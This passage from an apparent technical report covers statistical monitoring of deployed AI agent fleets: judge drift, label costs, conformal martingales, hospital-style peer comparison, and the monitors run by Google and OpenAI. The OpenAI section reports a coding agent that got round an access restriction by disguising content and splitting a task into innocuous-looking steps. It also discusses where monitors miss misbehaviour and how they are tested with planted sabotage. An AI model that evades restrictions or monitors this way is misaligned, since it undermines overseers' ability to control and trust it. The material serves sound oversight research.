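The z-test's speed is misleading because 16 of its 60 runs on replies and 10 of its runs on summaries raised an alarm before anything had changed. The e-process stayed well within its 10% limit on false alarms, but it needed about 100 anchor ratings to detect the new judge. The change, which Li calls a silent version bump, was from a Pro model to a Flash model. That is a larger step than many updates, so a subtler one could take longer to detect.

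To decide what drifted, Li compares the times of the two alarms. The method attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or within a set number of items after the main alarm, and to the system otherwise. A stricter judge also lowers the ratings of new items, so the main alarm can sound first and lead the method to wrongly attribute the drift to the system. Li tested this by telling the judge to score more harshly. On replies, the method made this error in 29 of 120 runs when it waited 50 items for the anchor alarm, and in 10 when it waited 300. On summaries, where the ratings fell further, the longer wait reduced the errors from five to none.

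The anchors also have to keep pace with the main monitor. In a test with a larger artificial shift, Li used 50 anchors and re-rated one every 20 items. For replies, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge alone to the system. With 200 anchors and one re-rated every five items, it made no such errors.

When both the judge and the system have changed, the method reports only the change in the judge, because the main ratings can no longer be trusted. The operator must then set a new baseline before looking for a fault in the system. The anchors can also become outdated if the company's idea of a good answer changes, and the method may miss a judge that has changed on only one topic. Even with a stable judge, the main monitor caught only 41 of 60 real declines in reply quality.

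### What labels cost

The guarantee on a failure rate depends on labels, which are verdicts on whether each case was right or wrong, and people take a long time to produce them. At Erbacher's pace of 12 cases an hour, one reviewer would need almost 19 hours for the 223 reviews in the refund example, and the fleet would have granted about 370,000 refunds by then. Model judges are much cheaper than human reviewers. At the prices Li reports, rating all 500,000 conversations the marketplace handles in an hour would cost about $780 with the strong judge and $98 with a weaker one. But people still have to check whether the judge is right.

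Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. A model labels many cases, people label a few, and the monitor uses the human labels to correct the model's average error. In its simplest form:

estimated failure rate = model's rate on unlabelled cases + (human rate − model's rate) on labelled cases

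If the model finds failures in 20% of the unlabelled cases, and in 18% of the labelled cases where people find 25%, the estimated failure rate is 20% plus the 7-point gap between people and the model, or 27%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the model is a poor judge, but a better model makes the estimate less variable. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began, and sounds an alarm when that bound rises above the permitted level.

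In their main language-model test, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B as it answered questions. From step 200, they gave it questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. Each step provided one case with a true label and 15 without. The average failure rate crossed its limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm near step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530.

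The improvement is modest, reducing the delay from about 250 steps to 220. The quality of the labelling model mattered as much. With the best settings, the average alarm came at step 450 with extra labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with extra labels from the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a monitor that can stop a deployment. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

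Monitoring the average rate since launch also delays the alarm. After 200 good steps, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit. If the same abrupt decline came after 2,000 good steps, the average would take about 800 steps to cross it, and the alarm would come later still. Zhang and colleagues describe the false-alarm guarantee as assumption-free because it holds however the data change or however bad the model's labels are. It still requires correct human labels on a random sample from every step, and a reference sample from a period when the system worked well.

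Cao asks how quickly a monitor can react when it may label only a small fraction b of cases. If the operator labels one case in 100 and a change occurs just after a label, the next 99 cases provide no evidence about the failure rate. Labelling more often once the evidence looks suspicious does not remove this first wait. Cao proves that the worst-case delay of any rule guided only by past labels is at least roughly:

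log A / h + 1/b

The first term is the time needed to collect evidence if every case has a label, and h measures how far the new failure rate is from the limit. The second term is the wait for a label. It is an open question whether any such rule can be that fast.

An operator can detect a change in the inputs, such as new kinds of customer question, without labels, and can respond by buying more labels. In Cao's simulation, the inputs changed at the same time as the failure rate rose from 7% to 14%, above the limit of 10%. A monitor that used the inputs to decide when to label raised an alarm after about 1,300 cases at every labelling budget. The fastest rule guided by past labels took 4,692 cases at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest.

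However, inputs can shift without making a model less accurate, and a model can fail more often without any shift in its inputs. Cao also tested a model that predicts incomes, trained on data from California. Its error rate was 17.1% there, 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota, although the inputs had shifted by a similar amount in the latter two. The input-guided monitor requested more than 99.7% of the labels after the harmless shift in Washington. In another test, on travel times, the failure rate rose with no change in the inputs. With a budget of 0.2%, the input-guided monitor missed the rise within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs, the rule guided by past labels missed it in two, and a combination of both missed it in 49. An operator that cannot predict how its system will fail would do better with the combination and a cap on labelling.

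### Weighted conformal martingales

The conformal p-values described earlier can also be used for betting. If new sessions are exchangeable with the calibration sessions, randomised p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects strange sessions can multiply their money by 1.5 − p after each session, so a p-value of 0.01 increases it by 49% and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. The running total is a conformal martingale, so Ville's inequality limits its false alarms.

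This bet also wins when sessions change harmlessly, for instance when a sale brings in more customers who buy lamps, and this can cause false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these by weighting the calibration data to match the current inputs. If lamp buyers are now twice as common, past sessions with lamp buyers count twice as much. The weighted martingale should then grow only if the outcomes for similar inputs have changed, or if the inputs have shifted too far for weighting to work. A second martingale tracks the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, this suggests an extreme shift in inputs. If only the weighted one does, this suggests that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

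In a test on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges remained reliable, so no alarm was needed. The ordinary martingale raised one anyway, whereas the weighted one adapted. The researchers also introduced harmful changes into three datasets and limited the chance of any false alarm to 1%. WATCH took 116, 190 and 173 cases on average to detect the changes, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a test that tracked prediction failures directly. When they instead guaranteed an average run length of 20,000, a looser standard, WATCH's delays fell to 102, 156 and 143 cases.

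The theory behind WATCH allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The first versions of the paper left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations, and say that their experiments are unaffected. Agent traffic could easily break the condition, for example if customers react to the latest reply that someone posted online. WATCH also scores each prediction against a true outcome, so an operator would need to find an equivalent outcome for an agent's session. Its tests used ordinary prediction models on tables and images, and its false-alarm rate on agent sessions is unknown.

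### Sequential tests against a simple threshold

Some monitors watch one answer or conversation and then start again with the next, so they need a guarantee for each conversation instead of one for an endless stream. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this task needs a sequential test. A separate model, called a verifier, rates the output after each step, and the simple monitor sounds an alarm the first time the rating falls below a fixed threshold. An operator sets the threshold using labelled examples. With 99 safe examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, the basic version of the method allows the threshold to flag at most four.

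They compared this monitor with the e-valuator, a sequential test that other researchers published in 2025. The e-valuator learns how ratings develop in correct and incorrect outputs, and accumulates the evidence in an e-process. One comparison used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Two other comparisons used harmful conversations and replies.

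On mathematics, the sequential tests caught more of the wrong solutions than the simple threshold but raised their alarms much later. The simple threshold flagged the errors it caught about halfway through the solution, when stopping could still save time and limit harm. On harmful content, a sequential test caught the most cases in one dataset and the simple threshold caught the most in the other, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier in both.

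The version of the e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. Estimation error is a likely explanation, because the inequality requires the true ratio between the probabilities of the ratings under failure and success, and the e-valuator has to estimate this ratio from examples. The simple threshold instead requires labelled examples that are exchangeable with the outputs in deployment, a condition that also limits conformal p-values.

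The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. With a false-alarm limit near 30%, monitors that used a specialised verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while monitors that used the model's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no computation to measure, caught about half.

Schirmer and colleagues point out that an operator can instead set the simple threshold to limit missed failures and accept however many false alarms result. The e-valuator lacks this option. Setting the threshold this way requires labelled failures similar to those that will occur in deployment, and the operator would have none for a new type of attack. Limits on missed failures and on false alarms both apply per conversation, so at the marketplace's volume a 5% false-alarm rate would be workable only with an automatic response that uses few resources, such as asking a second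 model to check the answer.

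## Comparing instances that share the same weights

The forecasts and sequential tests described so far mostly compare an instance with its own past or with a fixed limit. Fleet operators can also compare it with other instances in the same hour. This is especially useful when an instance has little history, and the same holidays, sales and outages affect the whole group. But instances serve different customers and have very different amounts of data, and among 10,000 of them some will look extreme by chance. Health regulators faced these problems earlier when comparing hospitals and surgeons, and most of the methods below come from their work.

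### Partial pooling

Suppose a language-model judge reads the marketplace's sessions and flags those that seem to break a rule. It flags 3 of 20 sessions from instance A, which started this morning, and 300 of 2,000 from instance B. Both rates are 15%, while the fleet averages 2%. A's rate may be bad luck because it comes from only 20 sessions, but luck cannot plausibly explain B's. Partial pooling accounts for this difference in sample size by estimating each instance's rate from both its own data and the fleet's.

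The marketplace first describes how rates vary across the fleet, here with the distribution Beta(2, 98). Its mean is 2%, and about 95% of instances have rates between 0.25% and 5.5%. The distribution counts as much as 100 sessions with two flags, so for an instance with x flags in n sessions:

estimated rate = (2 + x) / (100 + n)

The estimate is 5/120, or 4.2%, for A and 302/2,100, or 14.4%, for B. A's own record gets a weight of 17% (20 sessions out of 120), while B's gets 95%.

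The same calculation gives the probability that an instance's true rate exceeds a limit. For a limit of 5%, it is about 28% for A and almost 100% for B. Whether 28% justifies a review depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling* (Austin, 2008) derives rules that minimise the expected loss from misclassifying hospitals. If the loss from each kind of error is fixed, and missing a faulty instance is nine times as bad as reviewing a sound one, the marketplace should review any instance with a probability above 10%, including A.

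Without pooling, an operator can mistake a chance result for an instance's normal behaviour. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the British government set hospital trusts in England targets for reducing MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, based on each trust's count in 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had 23 cases that year, down from 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target in three of the next four years, partly because one lucky year had made the target so strict. The paper recommends using a baseline from several periods or, failing that, partial pooling. An operator who sets an instance's limit from one quiet week would likewise risk making it too strict.

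Faulty instances also contribute to the fleet distribution they are compared with, which matters when there are few peers. One faulty instance among 10,000 barely changes the distribution, but one among ten Greek-speaking instances could widen it enough to look ordinary. According to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Massachusetts has so few cardiac surgery hospitals that its monitoring programme also leaves out each hospital in turn and assesses it using data from the others.

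Pooling also cannot make up for missing data. In the simulations in *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals*, every method had very low power to detect small outlying hospitals. The paper cites the US agency that runs Medicare, which found that 500 patients per hospital were enough to identify poor performers. A marketplace instance has that many conversations in ten hours, though detecting rarer events takes more.

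### Adjusting for different users and tasks

An instance that handles angry customers will collect more flags than one that answers questions about opening times. Case-mix adjustment compares each instance's flags with the number expected for its particular sessions. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain the method for hospitals. A risk model gives each patient a probability of dying, the sum of these probabilities is the hospital's expected number of deaths, and:

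adjusted rate = (observed / expected) × overall rate

Suppose the judge flags 5% of disputes and 1% of routine questions across the fleet, for an overall rate of 2%.

| | Instance C | Instance D |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 800 | 0 |
| Routine questions | 200 | 1,000 |
| Observed flags | 44 | 22 |
| Unadjusted rate | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Expected flags | 42 | 10 |
| Adjusted rate | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Before adjustment, C looks twice as bad as D. After adjustment, C is ordinary and D has more than twice the flags it should.

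The adjustment should use only facts settled before the instance acts, such as the customer's opening request. Adjusting for conversation length would hide the fault, because a confused instance makes conversations longer. Adjusting for whether a session is a dispute has the same problem if instances label their own sessions.

Some differences come from the hospital or instance rather than the individual case. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding*, which presents a method for comparing transplant providers, notes that estimates of such effects become more precise with more providers, not with more patient records. If the marketplace's instances depend on 12 regional warehouses, there are still only 12 warehouses to compare, even with a million sessions.

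A change in case mix can also alter the number of false alarms. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data and found fewer false alarms when patients' average risk was higher. An operator whose customers change may therefore need to reset its thresholds as well as its expected counts.

Unlike hospitals, operators can have the marketplace send each new customer to a randomly chosen instance, so that case mix differs between instances only by chance. This works only for interchangeable instances, and a personal assistant that has worked for one user for months has no comparable peer.

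### Variation that remains after adjustment

If instance D's expected count of 10 is exactly right and flags are independent, the probability that it receives 22 or more is about 0.0007. This calculation uses what Pavlou and colleagues call the common-mean model, in which all units have the same true performance and their results differ only by chance. Hospitals usually differ by more than chance would explain, partly because risk adjustment is imperfect. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and a monitor that doesn't account for it flags too many units.

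A random-effects model allows true performance to vary between units. Suppose that, even after adjustment, the true rates of healthy instances have a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The variance of D's count then rises from 10 to 10 + (0.3 × 10)², or 19, so its 12 extra flags are 2.8 standard deviations above expectation instead of 3.8. At D's current rate, which is 120% above expectation, collecting more sessions could raise this to at most 120/30, or four, standard deviations.

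Pavlou and colleagues compared the methods on British audit data. Among 41 hospitals that performed heart surgery, the random-effects models and a common-mean model corrected for overdispersion together flagged three outliers but agreed on only one. Among 88 hospitals that performed a procedure to open blocked arteries, they flagged seven and agreed on two. The uncorrected common-mean model flagged several more. The corrected methods generally gave similar p-values, so much of the disagreement was over hospitals near the threshold.

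Copies of a model have the same weights, so they should fit the common-mean assumption better than hospitals do. Any variation left after adjustment must come from chance or from their prompts, tools, memory and users. That is a reason to look for its cause before widening the limits to allow for it. Pavlou and colleagues describe the variance between units as acceptable, but the data can only show how large it is. If hundreds of instances have a badly translated prompt, their extra flags increase the estimated variance, and the wider limits help hide the fault.

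### Testing 10,000 instances at once

With a 5% threshold, about 500 of 10,000 healthy instances would trigger an alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found a similar problem in HealthGrades, an American rating system that gave hospitals one star if their results fell in the worst 5% expected by chance and five stars if they fell in the best 5%. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals received each rating, which suggests that a third to a half of those ratings were due to chance.

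The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 10,000 instances, each instance needs a p-value of:

0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005

The correction works however the instances depend on one another, but it misses many real faults. Instance D's p-value of 0.0007 is far too high to meet the corrected threshold. With twice as many sessions at the same rates, D would have 44 flags against an expected 20. Its p-value would then be about 0.0000024, which meets the threshold, but only if the marketplace ignores overdispersion. With the 30% variation described above, no number of sessions at these rates would be enough, because D's rate is four standard deviations above the mean, and a result that high has a probability of about 0.00003.

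The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged instances that are actually healthy. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* sets out the steps for comparing kidney centres:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m units and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the permitted false discovery rate, q.
3. Find the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most (k/m) × q.
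4. Flag the units ranked 1 to k.

With 10,000 instances and q at 5%, the limit is 0.000005 for the first instance and rises by the same amount with each rank. In the example below, every p-value after the sixth is also above its limit.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.000010 |
| 3 | 0.000012 | 0.000015 |
| 4 | 0.000023 | 0.000020 |
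| 5 | 0.000024 | 0.000025 |
| 6 | 0.000060 | 0.000030 |

Bonferroni would flag two instances, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags five. It flags the fourth even though that instance's p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth is below its limit. *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* reports a real comparison, in which uncorrected limits flagged 15 units and controlling the false discovery rate at 5% flagged seven.

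A false discovery rate of 5% means that, over many rounds of testing, at most 5% of flagged instances will be healthy on average. It does not limit the number of faults missed. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but it covers only the average. There might be no false alarms for weeks, then hundreds in one afternoon when an outage disturbs many instances at once. Repeating the procedure every hour also requires the protection over time described in the previous section.

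Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how the English health regulator used such methods to monitor more than 200,000 indicators at once for excess deaths. That is equivalent to 20 scores for each of 10,000 instances, a larger scale than the marketplace would need for a single score. In a separate programme, the regulator used statistics to decide which trusts to inspect, not to judge them, and inspected those that seemed most at risk and a random sample of the rest. An operator could choose instances to review in the same way, because random reviews can reveal faults that the scores miss.

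### Copies that err together

A fault in a model's weights is present in every instance that shares them, although an instance can also develop a fault of its own. This distinguishes instances from the helicopters described earlier, which might seem a closer precedent than hospitals because they share a design. Unlike weights, gearboxes wear out, and each does so separately, so a failing one stands out from the others. A phrase that confuses one instance is likely to confuse the rest, so the independence that many comparisons of hospitals or machines assume is much less plausible for instances that share weights.

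Even weak dependence greatly reduces what a fleet average can show. If the scores of any two instances have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for estimating their common mean is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 instances and a correlation of 0.01:

n_eff = 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 99

The 10,000 instances provide as much information about the mean as 99 independent ones. Adding more instances would barely improve the estimate, because the effective sample size, n_eff, cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

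This changes how to interpret the marketplace's jump from 20,000 to 25,000 refunds an hour. If instances were independent, the hourly total would have a standard deviation of about 139, and the jump would be 36 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,390 and the jump is 3.6 standard deviations. That is still strong evidence of a change, but a rise of 1,000 refunds would be unremarkable, at less than one standard deviation instead of seven.

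The marketplace can estimate the correlation from its records. If past hourly totals, adjusted for the time of day, had a standard deviation of about 1,390 instead of the 139 expected if errors were independent, the correlation is about 0.01. This estimate reflects only errors that become more or less frequent in many copies at the same time. A mistake that every copy has made at the same rate since launch causes no extra variation in the totals.

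Some comparisons still work when instances' behaviour is correlated. If a supplier's outage adds two tool calls to every conversation, each instance's average and the fleet's average both rise by two, so the difference between them stays the same. Peer comparison therefore filters out shared disturbances, but it also misses faults that affect every instance equally.

### Common-mode changes

Peer comparison could not detect the marketplace's Monday update, because a new version that raises every score by c also raises the fleet average by c:

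(xᵢ + c) − (x̄ + c) = xᵢ − x̄

Partial pooling also misses the change if the marketplace refits the fleet distribution afterwards, and case-mix adjustment misses it if the marketplace recalculates the expected counts.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared each trust's change in MRSA infection rates between 2006–07 and 2007–08 with the overall change, a fall of 30%. A trust whose rate fell by 30% was therefore average, and the comparison showed only which trusts had done better or worse than that. The national improvement was visible only against the previous year. To detect a common-mode change, an operator likewise needs a reference outside the current fleet.

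When the marketplace installs a new model, it could leave 500 randomly chosen instances on the old version as a comparison group. These instances handle 25,000 conversations an hour, enough to measure a 4% refund rate with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points if conversations are independent. A rate of 5% on the new version would then be about eight standard errors higher. A holiday or outage should affect both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Copies of one version may still err together, so the marketplace should compare the two versions for several days. It also needs access to the old version, which a provider may withdraw.

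Fixed probe questions, like those in the model identity tests described earlier, provide another reference, but they reveal changes only in the behaviour they test. A fleet operator should send its probes to complete instances, with their prompts and tools, because testing the bare model would miss faults such as a mistranslated prompt. Before retiring a version, the operator should also save its answers to the probes.

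*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a fixed baseline for each AI agent in a bank. Before deployment, the agent completes between 50 and 500 validation runs, depending on the risk, and people must approve at least 10% of its written reasoning. An embedding model converts the reasoning into lists of numbers, and the average of these lists is the baseline. In deployment, the monitor measures the angle between the baseline and the average for the latest 100 runs. Because the baseline does not depend on other agents, a shift that affected all of them would still be visible.

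The threshold has to account for both sample sizes, because the monitor compares an average of 500 validation runs with a noisier average of 100 runs. Splitting the validation runs in half and measuring the difference between the halves compares two averages of 250 runs, which differ less by chance. In simulation, a threshold set this way was so tight that it flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents, when the target was 5%. Resampling with the correct sizes fixed this, and the monitor then flagged all seven agents with injected drift and none of the ten unchanged ones. The simulation used artificial vectors and a large shift, so it shows that the calculation works but not how well the monitor would detect faults in real agents.

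When a provider changes the underlying model, Narayanan and Nagaraj require the bank to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one. This prevents a comparison between incompatible versions, but it also removes the outside reference just when all instances are most likely to change in the same way. Running the same probes on both versions before the switch would preserve a way to compare them.

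### A map of instances by their answers

Perspective-space methods ask a set of models the same questions and compare the models by their answers. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that places each model on a map, with models that answer alike close together. It needs only the models' answers, so it works for models whose weights are secret.

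One of their examples closely resembles a fleet with shared weights. They made 550 versions of one model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, by adding a different sentence before every question. Half the sentences praised the statistician R. A. Fisher's work and half described his support for eugenics. The answers to 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups on the map. A version's position also helped predict how often it said yes when asked whether Fisher was great, a question not among the 100.

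A map from a single date shows only relative positions, so it would miss a common-mode change. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper first released in December 2025, put several dates on one map, which they call the temporal data kernel perspective space. It takes four steps:

1. Ask every instance the same M questions on each date, R times each.
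2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model.
3. Average the R lists for each question. The averages for instance n on date t form a table, X̄ₙ(t), with one row per question.
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of tables, including tables from different dates, and find points z on a map whose distances match as closely as possible.

In symbols, with i and j standing for any two combinations of instance and date, the distances and the quantity to minimise are:

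Dᵢⱼ = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖

Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)²

If every instance changes in the same way, the whole cloud of points moves between dates. However, the averaging in step 3 makes rare harmful answers harder to detect. If one answer in 25 turns harmful, the average for that question moves by only a twenty-fifth of the distance between a normal answer and a harmful one.

### Tests for movement on the map

An instance's point will move slightly between dates even if nothing has changed, because the instance's answers are partly random. Bridgeford and Helm's instance-level test measures how far the point has moved. Like the MMD test described earlier, it then uses repeated shuffling. It shuffles the instance's answers to each question between the two dates to find how often chance alone would move the point as far.

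The group-level test compares two clouds of points using the energy distance:

E = 2D̄(t, t′) − D̄(t, t) − D̄(t′, t′)

D̄(t, t′) is the average map distance between different instances on different dates, and the other two terms are the averages within each date. If the cloud has not changed, all three are similar and E is close to zero. To measure chance variation, the test randomly swaps the two dates for about half the instances and recalculates E. The test reuses the same map, so it takes far less computing than testing each instance.

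In simulations, the instance-level test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents as changed, against a target of 5%. The rate can exceed the target because shuffling one agent's answers also disturbs the map used to measure its movement. A second version avoids this by building the map from half the answers and testing the other half. The table compares the two versions with 25 agents and 10 questions.

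| Answers per question | False alarms: original / split | Changes detected: original / split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10% / 4–5% | 83% / 68% |
| 20 | 7% / 5% | 91% / 78% |
| 50 | 7% / 5–6% | 97% / 94% |

The choice of questions mattered as much. In another simulation, the original test caught 93% of changed agents when answers changed on all 20 questions, but 8%, barely above its false-alarm rate, when the same shift affected only about one question in 20. A general set of questions could therefore easily miss an instance that changes only its advice on returning lamps. When the researchers enlarged the shift on those few questions to keep the total change constant, the test caught 92%.

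Bridgeford and Helm also tested 99 agents that impersonated members of the US Congress. All used the same unchanged model, Ministral-8B. For two dates a year from 2018 to 2024, each agent answered questions by drawing on its own member's tweets up to that date. The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate), repeating each question 25 times. The researchers expected COVID-19 to affect the public health answers most, and included the candy questions as a control.

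The four clearest shifts on public health all fell within two years of the pandemic's onset. The closer a period was to the middle of those two years, the larger the shift tended to be (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The correlation was weaker for politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and absent for candy (0.01, p = 0.956). The group-level test gave similar results for Republicans, Democrats and all 99 together. Four embedding models produced almost the same pattern over time.

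This is good evidence that the map can register a real change in instances' knowledge even when their weights stay the same, but weaker evidence that it can detect faults. The study covers one event and 13 intervals, with no labelled faults, so it cannot provide a detection rate. The instance-level test also found changes in the answers about candy, which few operators would want to investigate. The test does not show whether a change came from the model, the tools or the data, and the researchers could narrow down the cause here only because they had kept the model fixed.

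Applying the instance-level test to a whole fleet would require a lot of computation. With 100 questions and 25 answers each, 10,000 instances would produce 25 million answers per round. Bridgeford and Helm needed about three hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, for 99 agents and one topic, so the marketplace would need about 300 hours even with a similarly small model. Larger maps may also need more answers per question. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* that the map's overall error shrinks towards zero if the number of repeated answers grows faster than the square of the number of models, though this condition may be stricter than necessary.

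Multiple testing increases the computation required. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 instances would require at least 199,999 shuffles per instance. With only 1,000 shuffles, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% could flag instances only if at least 200 had the minimum p-value.

A more practical plan is to test groups first and examine individual instances only in groups whose behaviour has changed. In simulations, the group-level test's detection rate rose from about 50% with 10 agents per group to over 95% with 80, while the false alarm rate stayed near 5%. The marketplace could therefore sample 80 of its 400 Portuguese-language instances, but only if someone had already defined those 400 as a group.

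Both tests also assume that each answer is independent of earlier conversations. An instance with memory breaks this assumption, and it should change as it learns about its users. Bridgeford and Helm suggest measuring such an instance's normal rate of change during a trial period, then looking for departures from that rate, but they have not yet built such a test.

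## What monitors of deployed agents have caught and missed

Companies that run fleets of deployed agents have published far less about monitoring than researchers have. Their accounts mostly describe layered review, in which a statistical check that takes little compute covers all traffic, a language model reads the sessions that look unusual, and people judge what the model flags.

### A cheap pass, a language model, then people

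In September 2026 Google was offering a monitor called Agent Anomaly Detection in private preview to companies that run agents on its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the first layer uses small statistical and machine-learning models to search the logs for outliers. A second layer examines each flagged session and gives a verdict with an explanation. A third can examine the individual tool calls and their parameters. The findings go to the customer's security staff.

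Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* follows an example through these layers. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a new starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The second layer, a language model, classifies the pattern as systematic copying. It reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking that user's access to the tool.

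The statistics flag the session and the language model interprets it, but an auditor checking the stock could produce the same calls. The 95% figure would be useful if about 95 in 100 such findings were right. Neither account includes a calibration check or a detection rate.

The marketplace illustrates why operators accept this arrangement. Suppose 50 of its 500,000 conversations an hour are aberrant. The low-compute pass flags 80% of those and 1% of the ordinary ones. The language model flags 90% of the aberrant conversations it reads and 1% of the ordinary ones.

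| Per hour | Language model reads everything | Cheap pass first |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the model reads | 500,000 | about 5,040 |
| False alarms sent to people | 5,000 | 50 |
| Aberrant conversations sent to people | 45 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 42% |

The first pass cuts the model's reading by 99% and leaves few enough alarms for about seven reviewers to handle, but it causes nine more conversations an hour to be missed. These figures assume that the model classifies unusual conversations as accurately as ordinary ones. Unusual but harmless conversations, such as the refunds for recalled kettles, may be harder to classify correctly. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, reviewers would receive about 500 false alarms an hour, and only 7% of alarms would be true.

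Google's monitor runs separately from the agent and analyses its logs, so it does not slow the agent down, but it examines calls only after they have happened. A customer's application can fetch the findings and block later calls if a finding's severity and probability exceed limits the customer sets.

The service covers only agents that run on Google's platform, use a recent version of its Python development kit and keep their logs in US storage. Other agents do not appear in the customer's list. Agents that qualify appear as "monitored agents", but Google does not analyse any of their logs until the customer switches the analysis on.

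### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months on the coding agents its staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

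The monitor covered tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split a task into steps so that no single step looked wrong, before settling on a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. A monitor that scored each step separately might have missed this case.

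OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. This is encouraging, but it does not show what share of all misbehaviour the monitor catches, because employees report only what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is probably easier for the monitor to detect too. Suppose the agents misbehave 1,000 times, 200 times conspicuously and 800 times quietly. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases, while the monitor catches all 200 of them and 200 of the quiet ones. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported but missed 60% of all misbehaviour.

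The number of reports also matters, but Tarre does not give it. Even if reported cases were typical of all misbehaviour, a monitor that missed 14% of cases would catch all 20 in a sample of 20 about 5% of the time.

Reading a random sample of unflagged traces would give a fairer estimate, but it would be slow because incidents are rare. Suppose the monitor covered 20 million traces and missed 1,000 incidents, or one in every 20,000 traces. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged traces to find ten incidents. At Erbacher's pace of 12 an hour, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and coding sessions are probably slower to read.

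OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The alternative is to plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor finds. In one such test, agents tried to sabotage changes to code, and OpenAI's latest monitor had a perfect score. The company notes that the test was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several ways. The monitor also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may become less informative in newer models.

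Less than 0.1% of traffic in these deployments went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. If the same share applies to traces, up to 20,000 out of 20 million could have gone unmonitored. OpenAI's research systems, where it trains and tests its models, turned out to be a much larger gap in coverage.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

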